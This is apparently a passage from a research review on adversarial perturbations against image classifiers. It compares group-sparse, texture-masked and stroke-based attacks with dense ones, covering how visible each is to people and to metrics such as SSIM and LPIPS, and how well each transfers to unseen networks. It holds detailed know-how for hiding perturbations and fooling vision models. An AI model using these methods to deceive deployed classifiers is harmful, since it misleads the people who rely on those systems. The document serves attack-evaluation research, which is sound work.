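There is reasonably good evidence that grouped changes lie on regions the attacked network uses, although part of the overlap follows from the method. There is less evidence that they lie on the object. In targeted attacks, some changes may need to lie elsewhere, because the attack must also build up evidence for the new class. In one example from the 2019 follow-up, StrAttack changed a flatworm's label to "knot". When Xu and colleagues confined the attack to the most important regions for "flatworm", the largest ℓ2 norm of the change in any block rose from 0.25 to 1.2. In the original paper, the changes that relabel an ostrich as a "unicycle" follow the shape of a unicycle's frame, although the photograph contains no unicycle.

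None of these experiments measures whether the changes lie on regions that most networks use, and the indirect evidence gives little reason to think they do. Two of Heshmati and colleagues' untargeted attacks, one on each robust network, produced the same new label, "snail", with different changes. GSE scored highly on its own source models, but only 4% to 18% of its targeted perturbations worked on another network. Some methods that train a generator include a mask of important regions, but those regions may not matter to unseen models.

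A perturbation may fail to transfer between networks even if it falls in a region they all rely on. Two networks may both recognise a dog by its head but respond to different patterns of light and dark within it. A change that raises one network's score for "streetcar" may then have no effect on the other's.

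## Whether structured perturbations are harder to see

Whether someone notices a faint change depends mainly on its contrast, the area it covers and the texture beneath it. A group penalty leaves most of the image unchanged, but the remaining changes have higher contrast. An attack also puts its strongest changes where the network is sensitive, and people may be sensitive there too.

### Contrast, area and texture

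Contrast is the size of a change relative to the brightness around it. A spot becomes visible once its contrast passes a threshold. That threshold falls as the spot grows, because the visual system combines weak signals from neighbouring positions, an effect known as spatial pooling. Vision scientists often model it as

D = ( Σ |cᵢ|^β )^(1/β),

where cᵢ is the contrast at position i, D is the detectability of the whole change, and β is usually about 3 or 4. This has the same form as an ℓp norm. A uniform change of c at n positions gives D = n^(1/β) · c, so with β = 3 the area must grow eightfold to halve the threshold.

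Texture makes changes harder to detect, an effect called contrast masking. Contrast already present in an image raises the threshold for detecting added contrast of a similar scale. A change of five grey levels (steps on the 0-to-255 scale) may therefore be visible in a clear sky but not in gravel.

Sen, Zhu and two colleagues measured such thresholds in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. Their participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation until they just noticed it. Ten perturbation patterns were applied to each photograph, including scattered pixels, solid rectangles and two dense attacks. The analysis is based on the 42 participants, out of 68 recruited online, who passed all four attention checks. The table gives some of the median thresholds.

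| Photograph | Pattern | Changed values | Threshold (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8-by-12 block, all channels | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | 101-by-101 block, all channels | 30,603 | 12 |
| Cat | Scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Pixels around the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | Scattered pixels, all channels | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | 101-by-101 block, all channels | 30,603 | 6 |
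| Panda | Whole image, all channels | 268,203 | 9.5 |

On the cat, the larger block has 106 times as many pixels as the smaller one, but its threshold is still about a third as high. This corresponds to a β of about 4.4, which means area affects visibility much less than strength does.

No pixel norm fits these results. The two red-only patterns on the cat change the same number of values, so at equal strength they have the same size under every ℓp norm. Yet people noticed the changes around the eyes at 37 grey levels and noticed the scattered ones only at 62. On the panda, changes to the whole image were harder to notice than changes to a block in the middle, probably because the block has a visible outline. The ℓ3 norm matched the judgements most closely, which agrees with the exponents in models of pooling, but it still left considerable variation.

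The experiment also included changes to 96 pixels in a block and to 96 scattered pixels, with all channels changed in both. Sen and colleagues report nine statistical tests, but none compares these two patterns. The medians they give are close, 35 for the block and 31 for the scattered pixels, but come from different photographs. They released their data, so someone could still make the comparison.

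### Fewer but stronger changes

The ImageNet averages that Xu and colleagues report for StrAttack show how grouping affects contrast and area. Dividing a perturbation's ℓ2 size by the square root of its number of changed values gives the root-mean-square change per altered value. The last two rows below give the results of the pooling formula if every altered value changed by this amount and texture is ignored.

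| | Carlini–Wagner | StrAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of values changed | 98% | 20% |
| Root-mean-square change (grey levels) | 0.34 | 1.18 |
| Largest change (grey levels) | 8 | 19 |
| Detectability, β = 3 | 22 | 44 |
| Detectability, β = 4 | 7.6 | 17.9 |

By this rough estimate, StrAttack's perturbations are at least twice as detectable. Part of the increase comes from their larger ℓ2 size and part from concentration. For any β above 2, concentrating a fixed ℓ2 size into a fifth of the values raises D, by 31% at β = 3 and by 50% at β = 4. On CIFAR-10, where the two attacks have almost equal ℓ2 sizes, the formula puts StrAttack's detectability 37% to 60% higher.

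Masking could reverse this result. On ImageNet, StrAttack would need to place its changes on texture that raises visibility thresholds about twice as much as the image does on average. Strong texture can do that, but the group penalty doesn't depend on texture. It may even lead the attack to change areas such as an animal's eyes, if the network relies on them.

The difference may not matter, because most viewers would probably miss either perturbation. StrAttack's average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes imply an average ℓ3 size of at most 112 grey levels. The patterns in the first table became noticeable at ℓ3 sizes of 188 or more, and a dense projected-gradient pattern on the macaw at 131 or more. But when Sadiku and colleagues ran StrAttack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average ℓ2 size was almost four times as large. That implies an ℓ3 size of roughly 170 or more, which some viewers would probably notice.

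Group-sparse attacks have a clear advantage over attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. The 50 saturated pixels from the earlier estimate would have an ℓ3 size of about 850, and people noticed the 96 scattered pixels on the panda at an ℓ3 size of about 205. It is therefore plausible that structured perturbations are harder to see than saturated dots, but doubtful that they are harder to see than dense perturbations that minimise ℓ2 size.

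### Placing changes where texture hides them

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein build masking into the limit on each change. For every colour value, they compute the standard deviation of that value and its two horizontal neighbours, and do the same with its vertical neighbours. The square root of the smaller result is σ, and the array of these numbers is the σ-map. Channel j of pixel i may then change only to

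yᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢ σᵢⱼ) · xᵢⱼ, with |λᵢ| ≤ κ.

All three channels of a pixel share the same λᵢ, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but roughly keeps its colour.

A value of 0.5 might have horizontal neighbours of 0.3 and 0.7 and vertical neighbours of 0.4 and 0.6. The two standard deviations are then 0.163 and 0.082, so σ is 0.29. With κ at 0.4, the setting for CIFAR-10, the value can change by up to 0.057, or about 15 grey levels. If both vertical neighbours were also 0.5, as on a straight vertical edge, σ would be zero and the value could not change. This prevents breaks in straight edges, which people easily spot.

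The square root makes the limit fairly loose in nearly flat areas. If a pixel's value is 0.5 and its neighbours in each direction are one grey level above and below that, the pixel can still change by almost three grey levels.

One of Croce and Hein's ImageNet examples shows why the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to visibility. An attack with no limit on each change altered 0.04% of the pixels but left obvious dots. An attack limited by the σ-map altered 2.7% of the pixels, and Croce and Hein could see no trace of it. A third attack altered the same share with the same cap on every pixel's change, and its changes were visible. They judged visibility from such examples and did not run a study with viewers.

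The σ-map makes the attack much less successful. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 2.2% accuracy when the search attack could freely recolour ten pixels, and 52.4% when it could change 100 pixels within the σ-map. A gradient-based version of the restricted attack lowered this to 27.6%.

*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar idea with people. It measured texture by local entropy, which is high where the grey levels around a pixel vary widely. The researchers ran the iterative gradient-sign attack on 80 ImageNet photographs, once over the whole image and once only on pixels whose entropy exceeded a threshold. Both versions continued until an Inception-v3 network gave the target class a probability of 99%.

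Thirty-five participants saw each attacked image beside its original for five seconds and decided whether the two were identical. They answered "identical" less than half the time for the dense attack and more than half the time for the attack confined to texture. The average difference was about 2.3 standard deviations, a very large effect. Since the network, photographs and required confidence were the same for both attacks, this is good evidence that placement affects visibility.

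Göpfert and colleagues go further and conclude that people do not perceive the textured version as different from the original. One of their own tests contradicts this, because participants called those pairs identical significantly less often than pairs that were identical. They also found that confining an attack increases the number of iterations it needs. With randomly shaped masks, an attack with a total strength of 43% of the maximum took 14 iterations, while one with 4% took 86. Each iteration can add to the change at the same pixels.

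Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, apply masking to a patch that, unlike most adversarial patches, is meant to go unnoticed. The patch measures 84 by 84 pixels and covers 14% of the image. To place it, they give each possible position the score

Σ Jᵢ · (σᵢ + a),

where the sum runs over the pixels under the patch. J is a class activation map weighted by gradients, σ comes from a calculation like Croce and Hein's, and a is a small constant. The best position is therefore one that the network relies on and that has enough texture to hide a change.

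The attack then minimises a classification loss plus the average of |change| / (σ + a) over the patch. The second term is an ℓ1 penalty that weights changes more heavily in smooth regions. The update also scales each channel by its current value, which helps preserve the colour.

Dutta and Zhang showed 20 pairs of images, with one clean and one attacked image in each pair, to 28 people with a background in machine learning. Participants could choose either image as the attacked one, or answer that both were clean or both attacked. They identified the attacked image 4.2% of the time for IAP and 94.5% of the time for a projected gradient attack confined to a patch, with changes of up to 16/255.

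The 94.5% figure is as relevant to group-sparse attacks as the 4.2% figure. The attack that people spotted almost every time left most of the image untouched, so confining changes to one region does not by itself hide them. IAP differs from that attack in placement, penalty and colour rule, and the study with participants did not test these differences separately.

### What SSIM and LPIPS can measure

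Many researchers use numerical scores instead of viewers. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images in small windows. With means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, the usual formula is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)).

The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by very small numbers, and identical windows score 1. The formula includes a form of masking, since the same noise lowers the score less in a window with more contrast. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of five grey levels leaves a window's mean unchanged and is uncorrelated with its contents. With the usual constants, a flat window scores 0.70, while one whose original standard deviation is 30 scores 0.99.

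LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained network and compares the activations at several layers. Its designers weighted the comparison to match human judgements of similarity. A score of zero means no difference.

Both scores are usually averaged over the whole image, which can understate how visible a group-sparse attack is. If SSIM is 0.70 in a tenth of the windows and 1 everywhere else, the average is 0.97, the same as for a faint change that scores 0.97 in every window. Dutta and Zhang therefore also compute the scores within the patch. On a ResNet-50, IAP has a local SSIM of 0.94 and a local LPIPS of 0.12, compared with 0.79 and 0.24 for the confined projected gradient attack.

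These scores also don't match people's judgements well. In Sen and colleagues' study, perturbations that participants found just noticeable had different SSIM scores depending on their pattern. The mismatch was larger for distances between the internal activations of an Inception-v3 network. On the macaw image, the median distance at the threshold of visibility was 1.8 for scattered red pixels and 13.6 for a dense attack. The attack was designed to disturb that same network, so the distance probably exaggerated its visibility. LPIPS uses other networks, but a perturbation that transfers to them could bias it similarly.

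In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 scores of this kind with human ratings of individual images. TOPIQ agreed with people most consistently, but its rank correlation with their ratings was rarely above 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks. They also ranked the attacks by combining eight quality measures. Natural Color Fool came first, although people rated its images as the most clearly modified.

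Most of the evidence for structured attacks comes from such substitutes. Xu and colleagues compared StrAttack with other attacks using the four norms. Kazemi and colleagues judged their low-rank perturbations by eye, and Shirian and colleagues used two learned distances. None of the human studies described here tested a perturbation made with a group penalty.

### How the viewing task affects the result

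Studies of dense noise give a baseline, but their results depend heavily on what viewers are shown. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the weakest perturbations but noticed attacks with a limit of 4.8, presumably in units of 1/255, with some consistency.

Much stronger noise can pass as natural when viewers have no original for comparison. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) presents an attack that disguises large changes as natural styles. In its user study, 130 participants saw attacked images one at a time and judged whether each looked natural and realistic. They accepted images with dense projected-gradient noise of up to 16/255 77% of the time, camouflaged images 81% of the time and images with visible patches 19% of the time.

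By contrast, Sen and colleagues' participants noticed a dense projected-gradient pattern on the macaw at a root-mean-square change of about two grey levels. They could step back to the original and watch the change grow, which makes faint differences much easier to detect. They were also looking for any change at all, and a slightly noisy image can still look natural. Someone who sees only the attacked image may therefore miss an attack that is obvious to someone who can compare it with the original.

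Fazlija and colleagues also showed images one at a time. Each of their 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 attacked images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants did not necessarily see both versions of a photograph. All the attacks were unrestricted, meaning no pixel norm limited them. Three changed colours and three used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

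They tested whether the average ratings of real and attacked images differed by less than 0.2 points, because an ordinary significance test that finds no difference does not show that two sets of images look alike. All six attacks failed the test. The hardest to spot, AdvPP, had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real images in the same experiment. Natural Color Fool averaged −1.69, compared with 1.03 for real images.

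Fazlija and colleagues then tested the attacked images on four more networks. Rank correlations between how unmodified the images looked and how widely they transferred were near zero, so visible changes didn't predict good transfer and weren't needed for it. This result may not apply to group-sparse perturbations, which have little in common with recoloured and regenerated images.

To test the claim about visibility directly, researchers would show people group-sparse and dense perturbations of the same photographs, made on the same network and matched for success. The test should include conditions with and without the original photograph. It need not be expensive, since Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study using their method would cost about £215 per attack.

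### Penalising the largest changes

Instead of concentrating the changes, an attacker can try to hide them by stopping too many values from reaching the permitted limit, where they can produce coloured speckles. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try this in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* by adding a penalty λ‖δ‖_∞ to the objective, while keeping the usual hard limit ε on each change.

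Their method uses the identity

λ‖δ‖_∞ = max z·δ over all z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ λ.

The algorithm stores an array v that serves as z. Each iteration moves δ by α(u − v), where u is the direction chosen by the original attack and α is the step size, and clips the result to the permitted range. It then adds β(2δ_new − δ_old) to v, where β is now a second step size, and projects v onto the set of arrays whose ℓ1 size is at most λ. This projection is soft thresholding with the cut-off chosen to meet the limit, so v affects δ mainly where the changes remain large.

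Suppose four values have changed by 16, 16, 6.4 and 0 grey levels, and v starts at zero. If the first step leaves δ unchanged, the default β of 160 makes v about (10, 10, 4, 0). The default λ allows an average of 2.4 per value, or 9.6 in total, so the projection subtracts 5.2 from the two largest entries and sets the others to 0, giving (4.8, 4.8, 0, 0). With α at 1.6 grey levels and u at 1 throughout, the next step lowers the first two changes to about 10 and raises the other two by 1.6. The perturbation becomes more even, which is the opposite of what a sparse penalty does.

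Dai and colleagues added this step to seven attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a ResNet-50 as the source model and a limit of 16/255. Average LPIPS fell by 17%, and six of the seven attacks became slightly more successful. For the gradient-sign attack with momentum, LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198, and the success rate, averaged over the source and seven other models, rose from 42.9% to 44.2%.

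In most cases the largest change stayed at 16/255, so comparing ℓ∞ sizes would have shown no improvement. But the perturbations did become smaller overall, and the reported signal-to-noise ratios imply that the momentum attack's ℓ2 size fell by about a quarter. To check whether the penalty had simply weakened the attack, Dai and colleagues also ran the original attack at a range of lower limits. At equal success rates, the penalised version still scored better.

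They also tried three penalties with the momentum attack:

| Penalty | Success | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 44.2% | 0.198 | 10.36 |
| ℓ2 | 44.6% | 0.258 | 9.52 |
| ℓ1 | 42.4% | 0.241 | 7.68 |

Lower is better for both LPIPS and NIQE. NIQE rates how natural an image looks without comparing it with the original. The ℓ∞ penalty, which favours even changes, scores best on LPIPS, while the ℓ1 penalty, which favours sparse changes, scores best on NIQE. The penalties also produced perturbations of different ℓ2 sizes, with the smallest under the ℓ∞ penalty, so the table does not isolate the effect of shape. Dai and colleagues did not test a group penalty or recruit viewers, and they call human studies the natural next step.

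Their results also show how a fixed limit can distort comparisons of visibility. At 16/255, plain projected gradient ascent has an LPIPS of 0.155 and a success rate of 32%, while the strongest of the seven attacks has 0.293 and 96%. The weaker attack appears less visible at 16/255, but the stronger one can reach 32% success with a much lower limit, and at that limit it scores better on the measures they report.

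The same problem affects comparisons of structured and dense attacks. StrAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack both succeed every time on the source model, so comparing their visibility there is reasonable. If the image also has to fool an unseen model, each attack may need larger changes, and the increase may differ between them. Dai and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested whether sparse and structured attacks keep their perceptual advantages under this requirement.

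## Transfer of perturbations optimised image by image

The other common claim about structured perturbations is that they fool unseen models more often than dense ones. For attacks that optimise a separate perturbation for each image, the direct evidence is a few tables that disagree. Grouped perturbations transferred better than dense ones in the StrAttack paper, but the sparsest of three group attacks transferred least in the GSE paper. Neither comparison isolates the effect of shape, because the perturbations also differed in size and possibly in how far they pushed images past the source model's decision boundary.

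### StrAttack on six unseen networks

Xu and colleagues made 1,000 targeted perturbations on an Inception-v3 network and tested them on six other ImageNet networks. They counted a perturbation as successful if the target class was among the unseen network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Attack | Inception-v2 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
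| Iterative gradient-sign | 27% | 22% | 27% | 19% | 16% | 19% | 22% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 25% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 15% | 15% | 21% |
| StrAttack | 28% | 27% | 25% | 25% | 26% | 25% | 26% |

StrAttack has the highest rate on every network except ResNet-50. About two thirds of its average lead over the Carlini–Wagner attack comes from the two DenseNets, where it is 10 or 11 points ahead. Its lead of two or three points on the other four networks could be sampling error, even if all 1,000 examples were independent, but the DenseNet gap is too large for that. Resizing might contribute to the DenseNet gap if those networks take smaller images, because resizing weakens a faint, fine pattern more than a strong block.

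The success criterion is lenient. An unseen network that still labels an ostrich "ostrich" counts as fooled if the target class, "unicycle", comes fifth. A randomly chosen class would be in the top five about 0.5% of the time, so the perturbations clearly have some effect. But because the 26% includes every image with the target class in the top five, the share that the unseen networks assign to the target class must be lower.

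In the main ImageNet experiment, StrAttack's perturbations also had an average ℓ2 size 56% larger than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. Size alone cannot explain the ranking, because the iterative gradient-sign attack had an average ℓ2 size of 2.2, about twice StrAttack's, but transferred less well on average.

### Three group attacks compared

Sadiku and colleagues optimised targeted perturbations on each of three networks, ResNet-50, VGG19 and the transformer Swin-V2-B, and tested them on the other two.

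| Source and unseen model | GSE | StrAttack | Nuclear-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to Swin-V2-B | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG19 | 15.4% | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| Swin-V2-B to ResNet-50 | 8.6% | 8.7% | 10.2% |
| Swin-V2-B to VGG19 | 18.3% | 19.9% | 19.3% |
| VGG19 to ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| VGG19 to Swin-V2-B | 4.3% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Mean | 9.5% | 10.2% | 11.7% |

GSE, which changes the fewest pixels, has the lowest average. Sadiku and colleagues describe its transfer as on par with that of the other group attacks, and say it beats StrAttack in the lower triangle of their table. GSE leads by 0.06 and 0.14 points on two of the three network pairs in that triangle and trails by 0.11 on the third, so the two attacks are effectively tied there.

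StrAttack's small overall lead may come from its larger perturbations. In the targeted tests where Sadiku and colleagues report sizes, its perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm 35% higher than GSE's on ResNet-50 and 9% higher on VGG19. They transferred better than GSE's from ResNet-50, by an average of 1.4 points, but no better from VGG19. Two source networks are too few to establish a pattern.

The nuclear-norm results are harder to interpret because the transfer experiment must have used a different setting from the paper's main targeted tests, perhaps a larger radius. In the transfer experiment, the attack fooled its source model 65.3% of the time on ResNet-50 and 97.5% on VGG19, compared with averages of 7.3% and 18.3% in the main tests. The perturbation sizes reported for the main tests may therefore not apply to the transfer experiment, and larger perturbations could account for the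 attack's lead in transfer.

Sadiku and colleagues also do not say whether a targeted perturbation must still reach its target class to count as a success on the unseen model. They define the success rate only as the share of perturbations that produce a successful adversarial example. The rates depend mainly on the unseen network, at 15% to 20% for VGG19 and 4% to 6% for Swin-V2-B. GSE and StrAttack perturbations succeeded on VGG19 more often when they were optimised on the transformer than on ResNet-50, which is convolutional like VGG19. The rates therefore seem more likely to count any new error, which a fragile network makes more readily, than only predictions of the target class. They probably exclude errors on clean images, because VGG19 misclassifies about a quarter of those, more than the reported rates.

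StrAttack therefore averages 26% in one paper and 10% in the other, but the two figures cannot be compared because the papers use different source networks, different unseen networks and probably different definitions of success.

### Scattered pixels and painted strokes

*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) compares attacks that limit the number of changed pixels without grouping them. Song and Jung used a ResNet-50 as the source and tested the attacks on five convolutional networks and five transformers. They limited each change to 10/255 and counted only images that the unseen network had classified correctly. The table gives average success rates and the rates for Wide ResNet-50, which has a similar architecture to the source.

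| Attack | Density | Wide ResNet-50 | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 10.0% | 29.3% | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 10.0% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 5.7% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 10.0% | 33.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| SparseFool | 12.9% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| GreedyFool | 12.7% | 24.4% | 15.6% | 5.9% |

All five attacks fooled the ResNet-50 on at least 99.95% of images. Song and Jung conclude that the perturbations overfit to the source model. Generators trained for transfer did better on average in the same tests. The two variants of Sparse-PGD change the same number of pixels, yet their averages on convolutional networks differ by almost six points, so transfer evidently depends on how an attack searches for pixels as well as on how many it changes.

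Density has a smaller effect over the range tested. When Song and Jung raised the budget from 10% to 12% of pixels, the average success rate over all ten networks rose from 12.8% to 13.7% for PGD0 and from 13.6% to 14.8% for unprojected Sparse-PGD. Perturbing a fifth more pixels produced 6% to 9% more successes.

The comparison includes no dense attack, so these results do not show that sparsity hurts transfer. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the dense gradient-sign attack crafted on a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for PGD0 here. But the gradient-sign perturbation can reach an ℓ2 norm of about 24, whereas changing 10% of the pixels by 10/255 gives 4.8. The benchmark also counts errors that VGG-16 would have made without the attack.

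*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested a very different structure, thin coloured rectangles painted over the photograph. The attack needs no gradients. It tries 25 random strokes, typically 24 by 2 pixels, queries the model on each, and keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the original class. Once the strokes cover 2% of the image area on average across a batch, the attack stops adding strokes and tries to replace existing ones with better alternatives. Coverage can exceed 2% on images that are hard to attack, because the limit applies to the batch average.

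Gupta and colleagues describe transfer as moderate between related convolutional networks and lower between convolutional networks and transformers. They count any change in the unseen model's prediction as transfer, which would include a correction of a wrong label. Random strokes of the same size would also change some predictions, so the experiment needs them as a baseline.

They also suggest that strokes expose a vulnerability shared by many networks, since the attack succeeded on 98.4% to 100% of images on four further architectures. In those tests the attack queried each network and chose new strokes for it, so the results show that it can find strokes to fool each network, not that the same strokes fool several.

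An untargeted STROKE attack stops as soon as the prediction changes, so it probably often succeeds by only a small margin. In a preliminary test, Gupta and colleagues photographed attacked images with a phone and classified the photographs with a ResNet-50. The success rate fell from 99% to 46%.

### How the margin can reverse the ranking

An invented example shows how a sparse perturbation can transfer better than a dense one in one experiment and worse in another. It reuses the earlier eight-value example, with source gradient g, a threshold of 6 and no limits on pixel values. The unseen model has the same threshold, but its gradient is 0.8g plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each value.

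A perturbation δ that moves the source score by 6 moves the unseen score by 4.8 on average. The noise adds a random amount whose standard deviation is the ℓ2 size of δ. The perturbation transfers if this amount is at least 1.2, which is more likely for a larger δ. The dense ℓ2 solution has an ℓ2 size of 1.26 and transfers 17% of the time. The group solution, at 1.87, transfers 26% of the time, and the single-value solution, at 2.00, transfers 27%.

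Now make every perturbation 1.5 times as strong. The average effect on the unseen score becomes 7.2, which is already past the threshold, so the noise can now only do harm. The dense perturbation has the least noise and transfers best. In general, if the attacker scales a perturbation of ℓ2 size s by a factor k, the probability of transfer is

Φ( 6(0.8k − 1) / (ks) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ranking reverses at k = 1.25, where all three perturbations transfer half the time.

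| What the comparison holds equal | Dense (ℓ2) | Group | Single value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source score moved by 6 | 17% | 26% | 27% |
| Source score moved by 9 | 74% | 67% | 66% |
| ℓ2 size of 2.00 | 79% | 33% | 27% |
| ℓ1 size of 3.03 | 17% | 41% | 66% |

The last two rows compare perturbations of equal size instead of equal effect on the source. At equal ℓ2 size, the dense perturbation transfers much better because it goes much further past the source boundary. At equal ℓ1 size, the single-value perturbation transfers better for the same reason. The ranking of the same perturbations therefore depends on how their size is measured.

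In this example, shape affects transfer only through the source score and the ℓ2 size. Grouping would have a further advantage if networks agreed more about the chosen region than about the rest of the image. Suppose the unseen gradient contains all of g in group 2 and 0.8 of it elsewhere. At the source boundary, the group perturbation then transfers 50% of the time and the dense one 30%. At 1.5 times that strength, both transfer 86% of the time. At an ℓ2 size of 2.00, the group perturbation still transfers less often, 58% of the time compared with 89% for the dense one. Smoothing methods instead try to increase the share of the gradient that the models have in common.

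The example fits some of the published results. If Xu and colleagues left κ at zero, StrAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack both stopped just past the source model's decision boundary, and StrAttack's larger perturbations should transfer better. The example does not explain why the gradient-sign perturbations, which were larger still, transferred less well. Its percentages are also not predictions for real networks, which are not linear and whose gradients probably differ in ways that are correlated between neighbouring pixels.

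### The elastic-net attack at four margins

Older experiments with an ℓ1 penalty provide real data on the margin. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) introduced the elastic-net attack, which minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

The elastic-net attack adds an ℓ1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective but does not use groups. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then applies soft thresholding. When perturbations were transferred on MNIST from an ordinary network to one trained by defensive distillation, the elastic-net attack reached nearly 99% success at κ = 50, while the Carlini–Wagner attack peaked at nearly 88%, at κ = 40.

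Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against changes of up to 0.3. They optimised each perturbation on three ordinary networks at once. The table gives success rates on the adversarially trained network, with the average ℓ2 size in brackets.

| κ | Untargeted, Carlini–Wagner | Untargeted, elastic-net | Targeted, Carlini–Wagner | Targeted, elastic-net |
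|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% (1.70) | 39.9% (2.64) | 1.1% (2.48) | 27.4% (3.21) |
| 30 | 71.3% (3.70) | 94.5% (4.19) | 69.4% (4.86) | 85.8% (5.18) |
| 50 | 99.1% (5.60) | 99.6% (5.84) | 92.9% (8.04) | 98.5% (7.71) |
| 70 | 99.0% (8.10) | 99.8% (7.72) | 34.8% (10.88) | 67.2% (10.36) |

For untargeted attacks, as κ rises from 10 to 50, the elastic-net attack's lead in success rate shrinks from 35 percentage points to less than one, and the difference in ℓ2 size shrinks from 55% to 4%. Sharma and Chen also found that strengthening the ℓ1 penalty improved transfer mostly at low κ. These results agree with the invented example, but the ranking never reverses, and the lead must shrink anyway once both success rates approach 100%. In targeted attacks at κ = 70, both success rates fall and the gap widens again, perhaps because the attacks often fail to reach such a large margin on the source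 networks.

Size explains only part of the elastic-net attack's advantage, as the ℓ1 penalty seems to help even at equal ℓ2 size. Linear interpolation between the untargeted Carlini–Wagner results at κ = 10 and κ = 30 gives a success rate of about 36% at an ℓ2 size of 2.64, close to the elastic-net attack's 39.9%. At an ℓ2 size of 4.19, interpolation gives 79%, well below the elastic-net attack's 94.5%. This comparison is rough because it relies on a few averages.

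The choice of unseen model may have contributed. Mądry and colleagues trained it to resist small changes spread over the whole image, which could leave it more vulnerable to a few strong ones. The earlier result on the distilled network avoids this problem, but it also comes from MNIST, whose simple greyscale digits have little in common with photographs.

### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test would have to hold either the margin or the distortion constant. It usually can't hold both, because a grouped perturbation generally needs a larger ℓ2 size to reach the same margin on the source model. The better approach is to run each attack at many values of κ, or many budgets, and plot its success on the unseen model against the size of the perturbation, using at least the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes because the ranking can depend on the measure. Dai and colleagues used a similar method to compare visibility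 at equal success.

Attacks compared on transfer should also have similar success rates on the source model. In the *SCOOTER* experiments, the unrestricted attacks that transferred poorly had also done poorly on their source model, so their low transfer reflected general weakness. The nuclear-norm attack has the same problem in the GSE paper, where it fooled its Swin-V2-B source only 54.9% of the time. If its transfer rates include images on which it failed to fool the source, they understate how well its successful perturbations transfer.

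A test of whether grouping helps should compare scattered and grouped perturbations that change the same number of pixels by the same maximum amount. Sparse-PGD would suit such a test because it has both an ungrouped and a grouped version. The pixel limit should apply to every image, because a limit on the average would let an attack change more pixels on difficult images. None of the comparisons described here matches scattered and grouped attacks in this way.

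Comparisons between attacks should also use the same definition of success. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes nearly blank images optimised so that one image encoder matches them to chosen pictures. That encoder retrieved the chosen picture first 93.9% of the time. A different encoder did so only 0.6% of the time, but it placed the chosen picture among the first five results 2.1% of the time, so a top-five criterion more than triples the measured rate of transfer. For classifiers, a test should include only images that the unseen model classifies correctly before the attack, and should report separately how often the model errs and how often it chooses the target class.

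Finally, all attacks should use the same source models. Sharma and Chen ran the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 30 and found that 4.8% of the perturbations transferred with one source network and 69.4% with three. This difference was larger than the ℓ1 penalty made at any margin they tested.

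## Generators trained to produce transferable sparse perturbations

Optimising each perturbation separately fits it closely to one image and one source model, which may explain why so few sparse perturbations transfer. An attacker can instead train a generator, a second network that takes any image and outputs a perturbation for it. Because training adjusts the generator's weights on many images, it favours patterns that fool the source model on a wide range of them. The trained generator produces each perturbation in a single forward pass.

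He, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, adapted this approach to attacks that change few pixels. Their method, TSAA, takes 6 milliseconds per image, whereas GreedyFool took about 20 seconds in one of their comparisons. Later methods add group structure or control how many pixels the generator changes.

### Separate outputs for strength and position

TSAA's generator has one encoder and two decoders. The encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of features. One decoder uses these features to compute an array r, which holds a proposed change within the limit ε for every colour value. The other uses them to compute a position score between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Scores above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a mask m. The perturbation is δ = r ⊙ m. SAPF and Sparse-PGD factorise the perturbation this way too, but they solve for both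 factors from scratch for each image.

Training minimises

L + λ‖m‖₁ + μ‖s − m‖₂,

where L is the Carlini–Wagner loss and s is the array of position scores. For a mask of zeros and ones, the second term simply counts the changed pixels. A pixel therefore adds the same amount to the penalty whether it changes by one grey level or by the full ε, so the penalty does not shrink the changes it keeps.

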